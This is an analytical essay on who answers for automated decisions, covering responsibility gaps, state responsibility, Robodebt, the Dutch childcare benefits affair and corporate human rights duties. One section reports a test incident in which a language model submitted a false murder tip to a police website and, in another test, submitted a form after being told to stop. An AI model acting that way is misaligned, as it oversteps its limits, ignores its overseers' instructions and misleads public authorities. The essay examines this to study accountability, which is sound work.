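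This would probably have stopped the welfare agency's fraud model. Deciding whether there are "reasonable grounds" to suspect someone takes discretion, and a model whose flags are wrong four times in ten is hard to call trustworthy for a decision that stops rent money. A test on a few hundred old claims would also have shown that the caseworkers were confirming every flag.

The weakest part of Green's proposal is its default, which has people decide mixed cases alone until someone proves that the algorithm helps. In his own experiment with Chen, people working alone had the highest rate of false positives, and the pooled analyses found that AI usually improves on unaided human performance. Keeping the algorithm out can therefore mean more wrongly accused people, so the agency should have to test its existing staff decisions as strictly as the model. Prior approval also cannot help a claimant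 whose payment stops by mistake under a system that passed every test. Green does not propose removing human review altogether, and institutional oversight would have to be combined with a working appeal.

### When the review is nominal

Green's worry about reviewers who legitimise bad systems is now called "humanwashing". *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares vague talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues used almost the same word, but Wilson and colleagues are more concerned with the law. They argue that organisations have an incentive to mention a human without saying what that person does, because some rules apply only to decisions made without a human.

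Under the data protection authorities' guidelines on the GDPR, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding token human involvement. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) goes further and proposes a "presumption of automation by default" where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, so that the organisation treats the system as if it were acting alone. The EDPS says its document offers no legal interpretation, so the proposal is only advice.

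Proof is the harder legal problem. Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign that the human role is not genuine. An agency could satisfy such a test by telling caseworkers to release any 15 per cent of flagged claims, and 40 per cent of the claims stopped would still be honest. A regulator could estimate *h* and *f* by reinvestigating random samples of confirmed and released claims, and so learn whether the caseworkers can tell honest claims from fraud.

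The same evidence matters under human rights law. If a state must protect people effectively by means of its own choosing, it can choose human review, but it then has to show that the review protects someone. A caseworker who releases none of the 400 honest claims adds nothing to the state's defence, and the state would have to rely on other safeguards, such as a month's notice or a check against payroll records. Similarly, a reviewer who responds to an appeal by looking at the same score and sending the same letter has not really examined the claimant's complaint, so the appeal is unlikely to count as an effective remedy.

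For the same reason, a state cannot be sure of meeting its duty by adding a reviewer to a system that outperforms its staff. If tests showed that the reviewer introduced more errors than they caught, the error argument would count against involving that person in each decision.

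## Why responsibility must be attributable, and how it gets lost

People mean at least four things by "responsible", and a reviewer can be responsible in one of these senses but not in the others. This complicates the argument that a reviewer who introduces more errors than they catch might still be useful because claimants would at least know whom to blame. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation links human oversight to responsibility in much the same way.

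### Four kinds of responsibility

| Kind | What makes someone responsible | Who this could be in the hypothetical welfare agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Having caused harm | Doing, or failing to do, something that contributed to it | The caseworker, the managers, the software company |
| Being blameworthy | Having control, and knowing or being careless about the likely result | A manager who knew that four in ten flags were wrong |
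| Owing an explanation | Holding a role that includes answering to the people affected or to the public | The agency, and the software company for how the model works |
| Owing compensation | Falling under a rule that makes someone pay for the loss, with or without fault | The agency, and perhaps the software company |

A careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a van has caused an injury but is not to blame. In many countries, dog owners must pay for bites they could not have foreseen. A minister may have to explain to parliament what an official did, even if the two have never met.

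Attributable responsibility requires only that somebody owes an explanation and compensation, so it can exist when nobody is to blame. Several well-known arguments about AI show something about blame, but their conclusions cover all four kinds of responsibility.

### What an effective remedy requires

The legal argument for attributable responsibility starts from article 2(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights:

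1. Anyone whose Covenant rights are violated has a right to an effective remedy.
2. A remedy is effective only if somebody examines the complaint and somebody has to repair the harm.
3. If nobody has to answer for a decision, the people whose rights it violates have no effective remedy.
4. States must therefore ensure that somebody answers for every decision that could violate these rights.

The first premise comes from the text of Article 2(3) of the ICCPR, which guarantees an effective remedy even if "persons acting in an official capacity" committed the violation. That phrase exists to remove official status as an excuse, so it would be strange if it created another. A government's argument that the wording presupposes a human violator, and so excludes software errors, would therefore be weak.

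Lawyers can cite the UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 31 for the second premise. The Committee wrote that states must investigate allegations promptly and thoroughly through independent bodies, and that a state which provides no reparation has not provided an effective remedy. Reparation can include compensation, a public apology and changes to the practice that caused the harm. The comment is hardly necessary to support the premise, though, since article 2(3) itself obliges the authorities to enforce any remedy they grant.

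The conclusion requires only that a *body* be answerable, which is less than some supporters of the argument want. Shany warns that the difficulty of identifying the individual behind an algorithm's acts might erode the right to a remedy, especially where many companies contribute to a system that behaves unpredictably. But remedying most violations doesn't require identifying that individual. The welfare agency can restore a payment, apologise and raise its threshold without establishing whose mistake it was.

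For torture, arbitrary killings and enforced disappearances, however, the Committee says that states must bring those responsible to justice. A prosecutor normally has to show that an individual had a guilty mind. If an autonomous weapon killed someone unlawfully and no individual had intended or recklessly risked the killing, the state could compensate the family but could not complete the remedy by prosecuting someone. The lack of an individual to blame is therefore a human rights problem mainly for the gravest acts.

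The argument is also narrower for benefits, because Article 2(3) covers only the rights in its own Covenant. The 400 honest claimants would have to show a violation of one of those rights, such as privacy or equality. The economic and social Covenant has no equivalent article, although its committee says in a non-binding comment on social security that victims should have access to effective remedies.

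### The responsibility gap

The best-known objection to demanding responsibility is that nobody can fairly be held responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among suitable alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine transfers control to the user through the operating manual. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is.

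Machines that keep learning while in use disrupt this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, an executive misses an important meeting after waiting half an hour on the 34th floor for a lift that adapts to the building's traffic. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a small child. Such systems learn by trial and error, so mistakes are unavoidable. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

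He accepts that some harms have always been nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth, working with a 20-minute signal delay, steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, society bears the loss. He claims that learning machines will make such cases common, and that it would be unjust to blame people for them.

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so his argument about control is much stronger for blame than for compensation. He also dismisses statistical knowledge too quickly. He says that knowing 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance guarantees nothing about a particular lift, and so does not help settle responsibility. But the welfare agency can know that about 400 of next month's 1,000 flags will be wrong, but not which. A manager who runs the system anyway has chosen to impose those errors on somebody, and is in a very different position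 from the technician in the sandstorm. Many fraud models also stay fixed between updates, so an agency can test them before using them.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Blaming the programmers seems unfair if they warned buyers that the weapon might choose wrongly, and so does blaming a commander who did not order the attack and could not predict it. Punishing the weapon makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

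Sparrow's argument is weakest on the commander's responsibility. An officer who launches a weapon knowing that it sometimes attacks people who have surrendered risks their lives, and criminal law often punishes recklessness. Sparrow's conclusion holds only when there was no warning of what the weapon might do, and an officer who uses a weapon without finding out how it behaves may be reckless for that reason.

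Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that writers had run several problems together. They distinguish four gaps:

- A *culpability gap* exists when nobody deserves blame for a harm. This is the gap that concerned Matthias and Sparrow.
- A *moral accountability gap* exists when the people involved cannot understand or explain to others why the system did what it did.
- A *public accountability gap* exists when officials cannot give such an explanation to a parliament, a court or the public.
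- An *active responsibility gap* exists when designers and users do not know, or do not feel, that they have a duty to prevent harm in the first place.

The classification is useful because different gaps need different remedies. If a caseworker cannot say why a claimant scored 0.83, better software might supply the explanation, but no software would make the caseworker deserve blame. The list omits compensation, which is the kind of responsibility a legislature can most easily assign.

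### Whether there is a gap at all

Daniel Tigard rejected the idea of a responsibility gap in a 2021 article, *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. In his view, moral responsibility is a flexible set of practices, such as asking for explanations, demanding changes and imposing penalties, that people can adapt to new technology. The gap seems unbridgeable only to someone who looks for a single person who fully controlled the outcome.

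Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a sufficiently senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, as part of the burden of high office. A welfare agency's director could likewise accept responsibility for its fraud model in writing. Claimants would then know whom to sue or question, and the director would have a strong reason to ask about error rates before signing.

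This is a good answer for explanation and compensation, because people can agree to take on both, as insurers and guarantors do. It is less convincing for blame. A director who signs for the model's mistakes may have to resign over them, but signing does not make the director guilty of an act they neither chose nor could have foreseen. Blame would have to come from something the director did wrong, such as signing without reading the test results.

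Acceptance in advance also works only if the person who accepts has the power to refuse the system. If the agency instead asked each caseworker to sign for the flags they confirm, the signatures would come from people who cannot change the threshold or see the evidence. The flexibility Tigard describes has a similar weakness. Practices can adapt to a new technology, but the better-informed party may adapt them to its own advantage. An organisation that buys a model usually knows much more about it than the people the model scores.

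### A murder tip that nobody decided to send

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, sent a tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website. The message began "I may have information regarding this case" and described seeing someone who matched "the description" near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, and the model left the optional name and contact fields blank. The message was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

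Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which says that this and similar incidents had "minimal real-world impact". The company judged from the transcript that the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone.

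The tip is a good test of the responsibility gap because no person chose the act. It was not an automated decision, since it did not determine anything about anyone, but detectives who took it seriously might have questioned someone who lived near that street.

Anthropic clearly caused the incident, since it built the model, designed the test and ran it on live websites, but blame for the lie is harder to assign. Under the Pennsylvania statute, which FindLaw reproduces, a person commits a misdemeanour by pretending to give the police information about an offence "when he knows he has no information". Nobody at the company knew about the message when the model sent it, and the model is not a legal person. On the public facts, nobody committed this offence, and to that extent Matthias is right.

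Anyone who tells a model to perform tasks on random web pages can expect it to come across forms, including some that go to public authorities. The instructions show that staff had thought about harmful actions but left out submitting such forms. That omission looks like ordinary negligence, which does not require that anyone could predict this particular message. How serious it was depends on facts that are not public, such as whether anyone reviewed the instructions.

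Monitoring was also slow. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it, and told the police on 7 October, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Anthropic stopped the automated test only on 28 September, although it had reported on 30 July that its models had misbehaved in cybersecurity tests. If the test ran unchanged between those dates, the company is easier to blame for those weeks than for the night of 18 July.

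Anthropic did explain the incident to the police and the public. Neither its account nor the police statement names an employee, and the police have not said publicly which killing was involved, so the victim's relatives cannot tell from these accounts that it was their case. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that Trump administration officials said the same day that they now require AI companies to notify affected parties and address such incidents. Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. If a state had violated someone's rights, the Human Rights Committee would count such a change as part of reparation.

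Nobody has reported a financial loss. If detectives had spent a week on the tip, the city could have tried to recover the cost from Anthropic without proving that anyone meant to mislead them.

All this was possible only because the company found the message in its own records and told the police. Until then, the police had an anonymous note that appeared to come from a witness. If somebody had run a freely downloadable model from an untraceable account, the same kinds of responsibility would have existed in principle, but the police could not have held anyone responsible. In practice, attributing responsibility depends less on whether anyone controlled the act than on whether records connect it to an organisation.

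Clearer instructions would not have settled the matter either. Search Engine Journal reports that in another evaluation, Anthropic told the same model to stop before submitting a form. The model submitted it several times because it predicted that there would be one more confirmation page. Nobody can blame a missing instruction in that case, so the criticism has to fall on whoever let the model work on a real site.

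### The person nearest the machine

A staff member who had to approve each form, and who read it, would probably have stopped the murder tip. If they had knowingly approved it, they would have been the person the Pennsylvania statute describes. So a human in the loop can close a culpability gap if the reviewer has the time and information to judge.

Matthias doubts this will often be practical. He argues that people cannot supervise a machine that knows more than they do or works too fast for them to follow, and that nobody would need a diagnostic machine if an expert were available to check every result. The second claim goes too far, since checking a form takes less time than filling it in. But if the test had produced a thousand forms an hour, one person could not have read them all but would still have approved them.

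The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for the human operator nearest to a failure, who is blamed for it despite having had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, and the operator similarly absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system and the organisations behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors and paid less attention to how automation had left crews with little practice for this situation.

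Another case shows how different kinds of responsibility can fall on different parties. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The company reached a settlement with members of her family within days. In 2019 a prosecutor decided that there was no basis for charging the company with a crime, but in 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and for doing too little about the inattention that comes from watching a machine that usually works.

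The welfare agency's caseworker is in a similar position. If a newspaper reported that a family had lost its home after a wrong flag, the agency could truthfully say that a staff member had confirmed the suspension. The caseworker's confirmation would then make it harder to find the people who chose the flagging threshold.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different test in 2018 for "meaningful human control" over an autonomous system. It has two conditions, neither of which requires anyone to be in the loop.

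The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The fraud model fails this condition in the case of the woman who fled her violent partner, because the reason for her moves cannot affect her score. Claude's message to the police also fails it, since everyone involved had reason not to send invented evidence to a murder inquiry.

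The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. In the welfare agency, the caseworker sees only flags, so they probably do not meet this condition. A manager who had read the test results and approved the threshold would meet it, even without seeing a claim.

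Tracing therefore shifts attention from the last person to touch the decision to whoever knew enough to be answerable. Its practical weakness is that an organisation can arrange its work so that nobody has that knowledge. The developers may know the model's error rate but not how it is used, while the agency's managers know how it is used but never ask for the error rate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that such a system is not under meaningful human control and that nobody should run it. Human rights law has no such explicit rule, but a state that could not name anyone who understood its fraud model would struggle to show that the model's suspensions had reasonable grounds.

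### How much responsibility overseers feel

Whether an overseer *feels* responsible also matters, since people who do not are less likely to object. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how limits on an overseer's choices affect this feeling. Each of 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble, and after each had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI system greyed out options it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

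Participants with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had known less and contributed less to the crash. Those with two options did not differ significantly from those with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups, so participants who felt less responsible did not hold the developer more responsible to compensate. This looks like a responsibility gap, although the ratings were on separate scales and did not have to add up to a fixed total. Faas and colleagues also did not ask about the organisation that employs the overseer, which is the most obvious party to hold responsible in the welfare agency.

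However, participants with only one option made better decisions than the others in the first nine rounds, while cutting the choice from six options to four or two made no significant difference. The only restriction that made the drone safer therefore left the overseer with no alternatives to choose between. Participants could still reject the remaining option, much as the caseworker can decline to confirm a flag, but across all the groups they rejected every option in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

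Participants who had two or more actions to choose from felt more responsible for the last crash than those who had one, even though no available action could have prevented it. They may not have realised that their choice made no difference. An employer could exploit this by offering staff a few options that change nothing, and staff might then accept blame that belongs elsewhere. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices".

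The participants were online volunteers, presumably with little experience of flying drones, and nothing real depended on their choices. Their answers are evidence of how people see their own responsibility, not of how much responsibility they deserve. Even so, the experiment suggests that an agency cannot rely on its caseworkers to know where their responsibility ends. Faas and colleagues recommend telling overseers clearly where it ends. The welfare agency could do so without changing its software by stating in writing who answers for the threshold and giving claimants the same document.

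## The responsibility of states

The state is responsible under international law for any of the 400 wrongful suspensions that breach its obligations, even if the welfare agency never tells claimants who is responsible for the threshold. The rules for attributing an act to a state do not depend on which official, company or program carried it out. The responsibility gap that Matthias and Sparrow described for individuals therefore rarely arises for states.

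The standard text on these rules is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them in December 2001. Many of them nevertheless restate customary law, which binds every state and develops from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. The International Court of Justice recognised the rule now in Article 4 as customary in 1999, and those in Articles 8 and 16 in 2007.

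### How an act becomes the state's

Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution means treating somebody's act as the state's own. Four articles matter most for automated decisions:

| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | How this could happen with welfare claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Any organ of the state, at any level | The agency stops payments that its model flags |
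| 5 | A body outside the state that the law empowers to use governmental authority | A statute lets a company decide claims, and the company's model stops payments |
| 8 | People acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | The agency instructs a private investigator to track claimants with software |
| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state acknowledges and adopts as its own | Banks freeze claimants' accounts unprompted, and the government then makes the freeze its policy |

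The welfare agency is an organ of the state, so its conduct is attributable to the state under Article 4. The rule applies equally to the acts of a junior caseworker and a minister. If the agency dismissed the caseworker and let the model stop payments by itself, stopping them would still be the agency's act and so attributable to the state.

The Commission wrote that a state can act only through people, who must have done something or failed to do it. A government might object that nobody acted because a model is not a person, but people bought the model, set the threshold, connected it to the payment system and left it running, and omissions count as much as actions. A claimant does not have to find those people, because the Commission's definition of an organ includes a whole department. The Commission was not writing about machine learning, so applying its work to automated decisions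 is an inference, though one that requires few steps.

In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about autonomous cyber weapons. They note that legal writers often turn to Article 8, which concerns people outside the state and requires proof of control. When a military command fields the weapon, Article 4 applies regardless of who or what executed the attack.

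A state agency cannot excuse a decision by arguing that the model behaved unexpectedly. Under Article 7 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility, an organ's official conduct remains the state's even if the organ exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions. The state can be responsible without intending harm, unless the particular obligation requires intent.

That last condition can reopen a gap. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, so if a state's weapon killed members of a group but no official intended to destroy the group, the state would not have committed genocide, though it might have breached other duties. Some obligations require only reasonable care, and whether a state has met them depends partly on what its officials knew. The 400 claimants avoid this difficulty if they argue that the suspensions were arbitrary, because an interference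 can be unreasonable even if nobody meant harm.

### Contractors

Article 5 prevents a state from avoiding responsibility by outsourcing its powers. The International Law Commission gives the example of a security firm whose guards run a prison. The state is responsible for how the guards use their powers over prisoners, even if the firm acts at its own discretion. But Article 5 applies only when the firm is exercising governmental authority. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it uses them, but not when it sells tickets. A firm that only supplies the fraud model exercises no governmental authority, so the claimants would rely on Article 4, since the agency stops the payments.

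Article 8 is harder to satisfy. In 1986 the International Court held that the United States was responsible for its own support of the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but not for everything the contras did. It would have been responsible for their abuses only if it had effective control of the operations in which they committed them. The Commission also excludes conduct that "escaped from the State's direction or control". The unpredictability of machine learning could therefore help a government avoid responsibility under Article 8. If the private investigator's software started collecting medical records that nobody had asked for, the state could deny that this was its act, but not if its own agency ran the software.

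### Private and foreign systems

When a bank's model rejects a loan application or Uber's software deactivates a driver, no state has acted. A state can still be responsible for its own failure to protect people, which breaches a positive obligation. The International Law Commission compares this to a crowd seizing an embassy. The host state is not responsible for the crowd's conduct as such, but it is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the building.

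A claim against a state is harder to establish when a private company made the decision. A claimant whose state benefit stops need only show that the suspension broke an obligation, while a borrower rejected by a private lender must also show what the state should have done to prevent the refusal. The state's knowledge can be decisive. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships because it must have known about the mines in its waters and gave no warning. By analogy, a government that had received credible reports of a discriminatory lending model would be in a weaker position than one with no reason to suspect it.

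If one country's tax authority gives its fraud model to another country's welfare agency, the country using the model is responsible for the resulting benefit suspensions, even if it cannot inspect the model. Under Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the country that supplied the model is responsible for assisting only if it knew the circumstances of the wrongful act and the act would also have been wrongful had it committed the act itself. The International Law Commission (2001) adds that, where assistance has facilitated human rights abuses, one must examine whether the assisting state was aware of the abuse and intended to facilitate it.

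A tax authority that handed over the model after its own tests had shown bias against foreigners might meet this standard. One that never ran the tests probably would not, so the rule gives suppliers little reason to test for bias. If a private company exports the model, its home state has usually not assisted anyone. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights said in 2017 that states should also prevent their companies from violating rights abroad, but its comment is not binding.

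### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover supposed benefit overpayments. Previously, when tax records showed more income than claimants had reported, officers checked the files, about 20,000 a year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the new system skipped this check. It took a person's annual income from the tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared each result with what the person had reported. It then asked the person to disprove any difference, and anyone who could not received a demand for repayment.

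Many people on benefits have irregular earnings. A casual worker might earn A$13,000 in six months and then spend six months on benefits without work. Averaging gives this worker an income of A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they truthfully reported none. To avoid the debt, the worker would have to find payslips that could be years old, since the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year.

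The Robodebt scheme used arithmetic, not machine learning. It had no human in the loop, and people had difficulty reaching one afterwards. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that for some periods the letters gave no contact number, and that people often could not resolve a dispute by phone or at an office. Published totals differ, perhaps because they count different things. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, while Field's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* counts more than 400,000 debts.

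In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The document that the minister signed in February 2015 mentioned a possible need to change the law, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The proposal that Cabinet's spending committee approved the next month did not mention the averaging or the legal problem. In April 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. Tribunals ruled against averaging in many individual cases, but the scheme ended only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law.

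In 2020 the Australian government cancelled the debts based on averaging and promised to refund what people had paid. A court approved a settlement in 2021 that included A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. In the terms of the 2001 Articles, the refunds are restitution, which restores the earlier position, and the payments for further losses are compensation.

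Holding individuals responsible took longer and went less far. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026, about eleven years after the pilot began. It found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading another department in 2015 and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister in 2015 and later prime minister. It did not refer either official for prosecution, partly because key admissions made during its investigation cannot be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

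None of this affects attribution. The two officials misled people while doing their jobs, and an official's improper motive does not turn an official act into a private one. Australia would have been as responsible when the first wrong letter went out as it was after the inquiry.

None of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) requires a person to approve each debt, although a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". The closest recommendation is that staff take each person's circumstances into account before starting to recover money. Where the government automates decisions, the Commission wanted a clear path to review, a plain explanation on the department's website, and published rules and algorithms that experts can examine.

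### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the tax administration paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and checked their entitlement later. For years it applied the law so strictly that parents who could not prove a small part of their costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. It also refused affordable payment plans to parents it classed as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", December 2020) that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law.

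A machine-learning model scored applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as a risk indicator, which was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no information about why the model had picked a case.

Officials did much more of the work in this scheme than in Robodebt. They read files, demanded documents and pursued debts, and some investigations began with suspicions about a childcare agency rather than a score. The affair is therefore weak evidence that the model alone caused the harm, and better evidence that human involvement gives people little protection when staff cannot see why a case was flagged and the rules they apply are harsh.

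In January 2021 the cabinet resigned and prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, partly because the tax administration is part of the state and cannot be prosecuted under Dutch law. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021 over the nationality data, although a fine on a ministry only moves money within the state. In 2024 a second parliamentary inquiry blamed all three branches of government, including the judges who had upheld the strict repayment rule until 2019.

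Article 4 attributes the conduct of legislative, executive and judicial organs alike to the state, and under Article 3 a state cannot excuse a breach by showing that its own law allowed the conduct. The years of favourable court rulings would therefore not have protected the Netherlands in an international case.

Reparation has been slow. The government offered each recognised victim at least €30,000. The authorities recognised more than 40,000 of the nearly 70,000 parents who applied as victims, but were still handling claims in 2025, over four years after the cabinet resigned. Some losses cannot be repaired. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 1,600 children of affected parents whom the authorities had placed in care, though it did not establish that the affair was the reason.

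### Pinning responsibility on officials

Both governments paid, but few individuals faced consequences. Italy has tried to settle in advance who is responsible. Its AI law, Law 132 of 2025, has applied since October 2025. Article 14 allows public administrations to use AI only to support their decisions, and makes the person who decides solely responsible for measures and procedures in which AI played a part. The law also requires that people can find out how the systems work and trace their use.

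Requiring a named official to answer for a decision tells claimants who is responsible and gives the official good reason to reject a score that nobody can explain. It also stops officials from blaming the software.

The word "only" causes problems. If an Italian welfare office used the hypothetical fraud model, the rule would assign responsibility to the official who signed the suspension, although managers chose the threshold and a company built the model. That official would be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The rule also fits the two scandals poorly, because nobody signed off on individual debts under Robodebt, and the Dutch officials who did sign were mostly following policy. Italian courts will have to decide how far "only" excludes the responsibility of others.

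Holding individual officials responsible cannot exclude the responsibility of the state. Attribution under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility does not depend on how a country divides responsibility among its staff, and Article 28 of the Italian constitution extends officials' civil liability to the state and public bodies. If legislators want individual responsibility to change how agencies use AI, they should aim it at whoever authorises a system. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme moved in that direction when it recommended that disciplinary findings be possible against former agency heads.

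### What victims and parliaments learn

A state can be fully responsible under the 2001 Articles without telling anyone what it did. Malik and colleagues raise this objection about secret cyber operations. They find no case in which a legislature reviewed in advance a state's decision to use an autonomous cyber weapon, and they propose that governments notify a parliamentary oversight body within 72 hours of authorising such a weapon. At most one of the six national bodies they assessed could lawfully receive this notice today, because the laws that give these bodies access to secrets often exclude operations in progress.

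Their objection applies to welfare too. The Articles do not give the 400 claimants a court to go to or a right to see the model's error rate. Those depend on national law, or on a human rights treaty with its own complaints procedure, which usually requires people to try the national courts first. National bodies can also be denied the facts. In Robodebt, officials concealed the averaging from Cabinet's spending committee and misled the Ombudsman.

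Some human rights lawyers therefore argue that accountability should cover a system's whole life instead of starting with a complaint. Before anyone builds a system, the state should ask whether a machine may make this kind of decision at all. They think a machine alone may never decide on bail or a prison sentence, because detention requires reasons specific to the person. During design, the state should assess the effects on every human right, not only privacy and equality, and build in ways to monitor them. Once the system is running, the state should repeat the assessment under independent oversight. If the system causes harm, the people affected are owed reparation as well as a corrected algorithm.

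These lawyers also reject unpredictability as an excuse, and suggest a state that deploys a system knowing it cannot foresee the effects may bear more responsibility. The 2001 Articles do not increase a state's responsibility on this ground. The argument works better as a claim about breach. If a state owes reasonable care, using a system without safeguards when nobody can foresee its effects is a reason to think the state failed to take that care.

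Assessment at each stage would probably have exposed the Dutch nationality indicator during design. It is less clear that assessment would have prevented Robodebt, because Australia had a legal warning before it built anything, and officials concealed it. An assessment helps only if somebody outside the department sees it. The Royal Commission therefore recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

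Services Australia, the agency that inherited the scheme, says the government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. The Royal Commission counted 57, and the government rejected the other one, which was to repeal the exemption that keeps Cabinet documents out of freedom of information requests. A proposal like the one of March 2015 could therefore still stay secret.

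## The responsibility of companies, developers and designers

Human rights treaties bind the states that ratify them. One of the 400 honest claimants may be able to complain to a UN committee about the state, but not about the software company that sold the welfare agency its fraud model. A driver whose account Uber's software deactivates cannot complain there about Uber either. Companies' responsibilities to these people come partly from soft law addressed to business and partly from ordinary legislation on matters such as product safety and discrimination, which binds companies whether or not it mentions human rights.

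### How closely a company is involved

The main soft-law text is the United Nations *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which the political scientist John Ruggie drafted and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed. Under the Principles, companies of every size should avoid infringing people's rights and address any harm they are involved in, even where national law requires less. But the commentary describes this as a standard of expected conduct, distinct from legal liability, so a company can ignore the Principles without breaking any law.

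To meet the standard, a company carries out *human rights due diligence*. It looks for ways its business could harm people, acts on what it finds, checks whether the action worked, and reports on it. What it must then do depends on how it is involved in the harm:

| Involvement | What the company should do | Who this could be in the welfare example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causing the harm | Stop, and repair the harm | A contractor that runs the benefits system and whose software stops payments by itself |
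| Contributing to it | Stop contributing, press the others to stop, and help with repair | The software company, if it recommended the model for stopping payments although its tests showed that four in ten flags were wrong |
| Being directly linked to it through a business relationship | Press the others to prevent or reduce the harm | The maker of the general model, if it did nothing to encourage this use |

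The agency is missing from the table because it is part of the state, whose treaty obligations bind it directly.

The boundaries between the levels are blurred. In 2017 Ruggie explained that a company's position depends on how far it enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it could or should have known about it, and how good its precautions were. Suppose the software company sold the model only for choosing claims to review, and warned the agency about the wrong flags. If the agency then used the flags to stop payments, the company would be linked to the harm but would not have contributed to it. If the company found out and kept tuning the model for the agency, it would be contributing.

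*Taking action to address human rights risks related to end use*, published by the UN human rights office's B-Tech project, applies the levels of involvement to technology firms. It includes design, promotion, sale and licensing among the activities through which a firm may contribute to harm done by a customer. A company that advertised its general-purpose model for detecting benefit fraud could therefore no longer claim to be merely linked to harm from that use.

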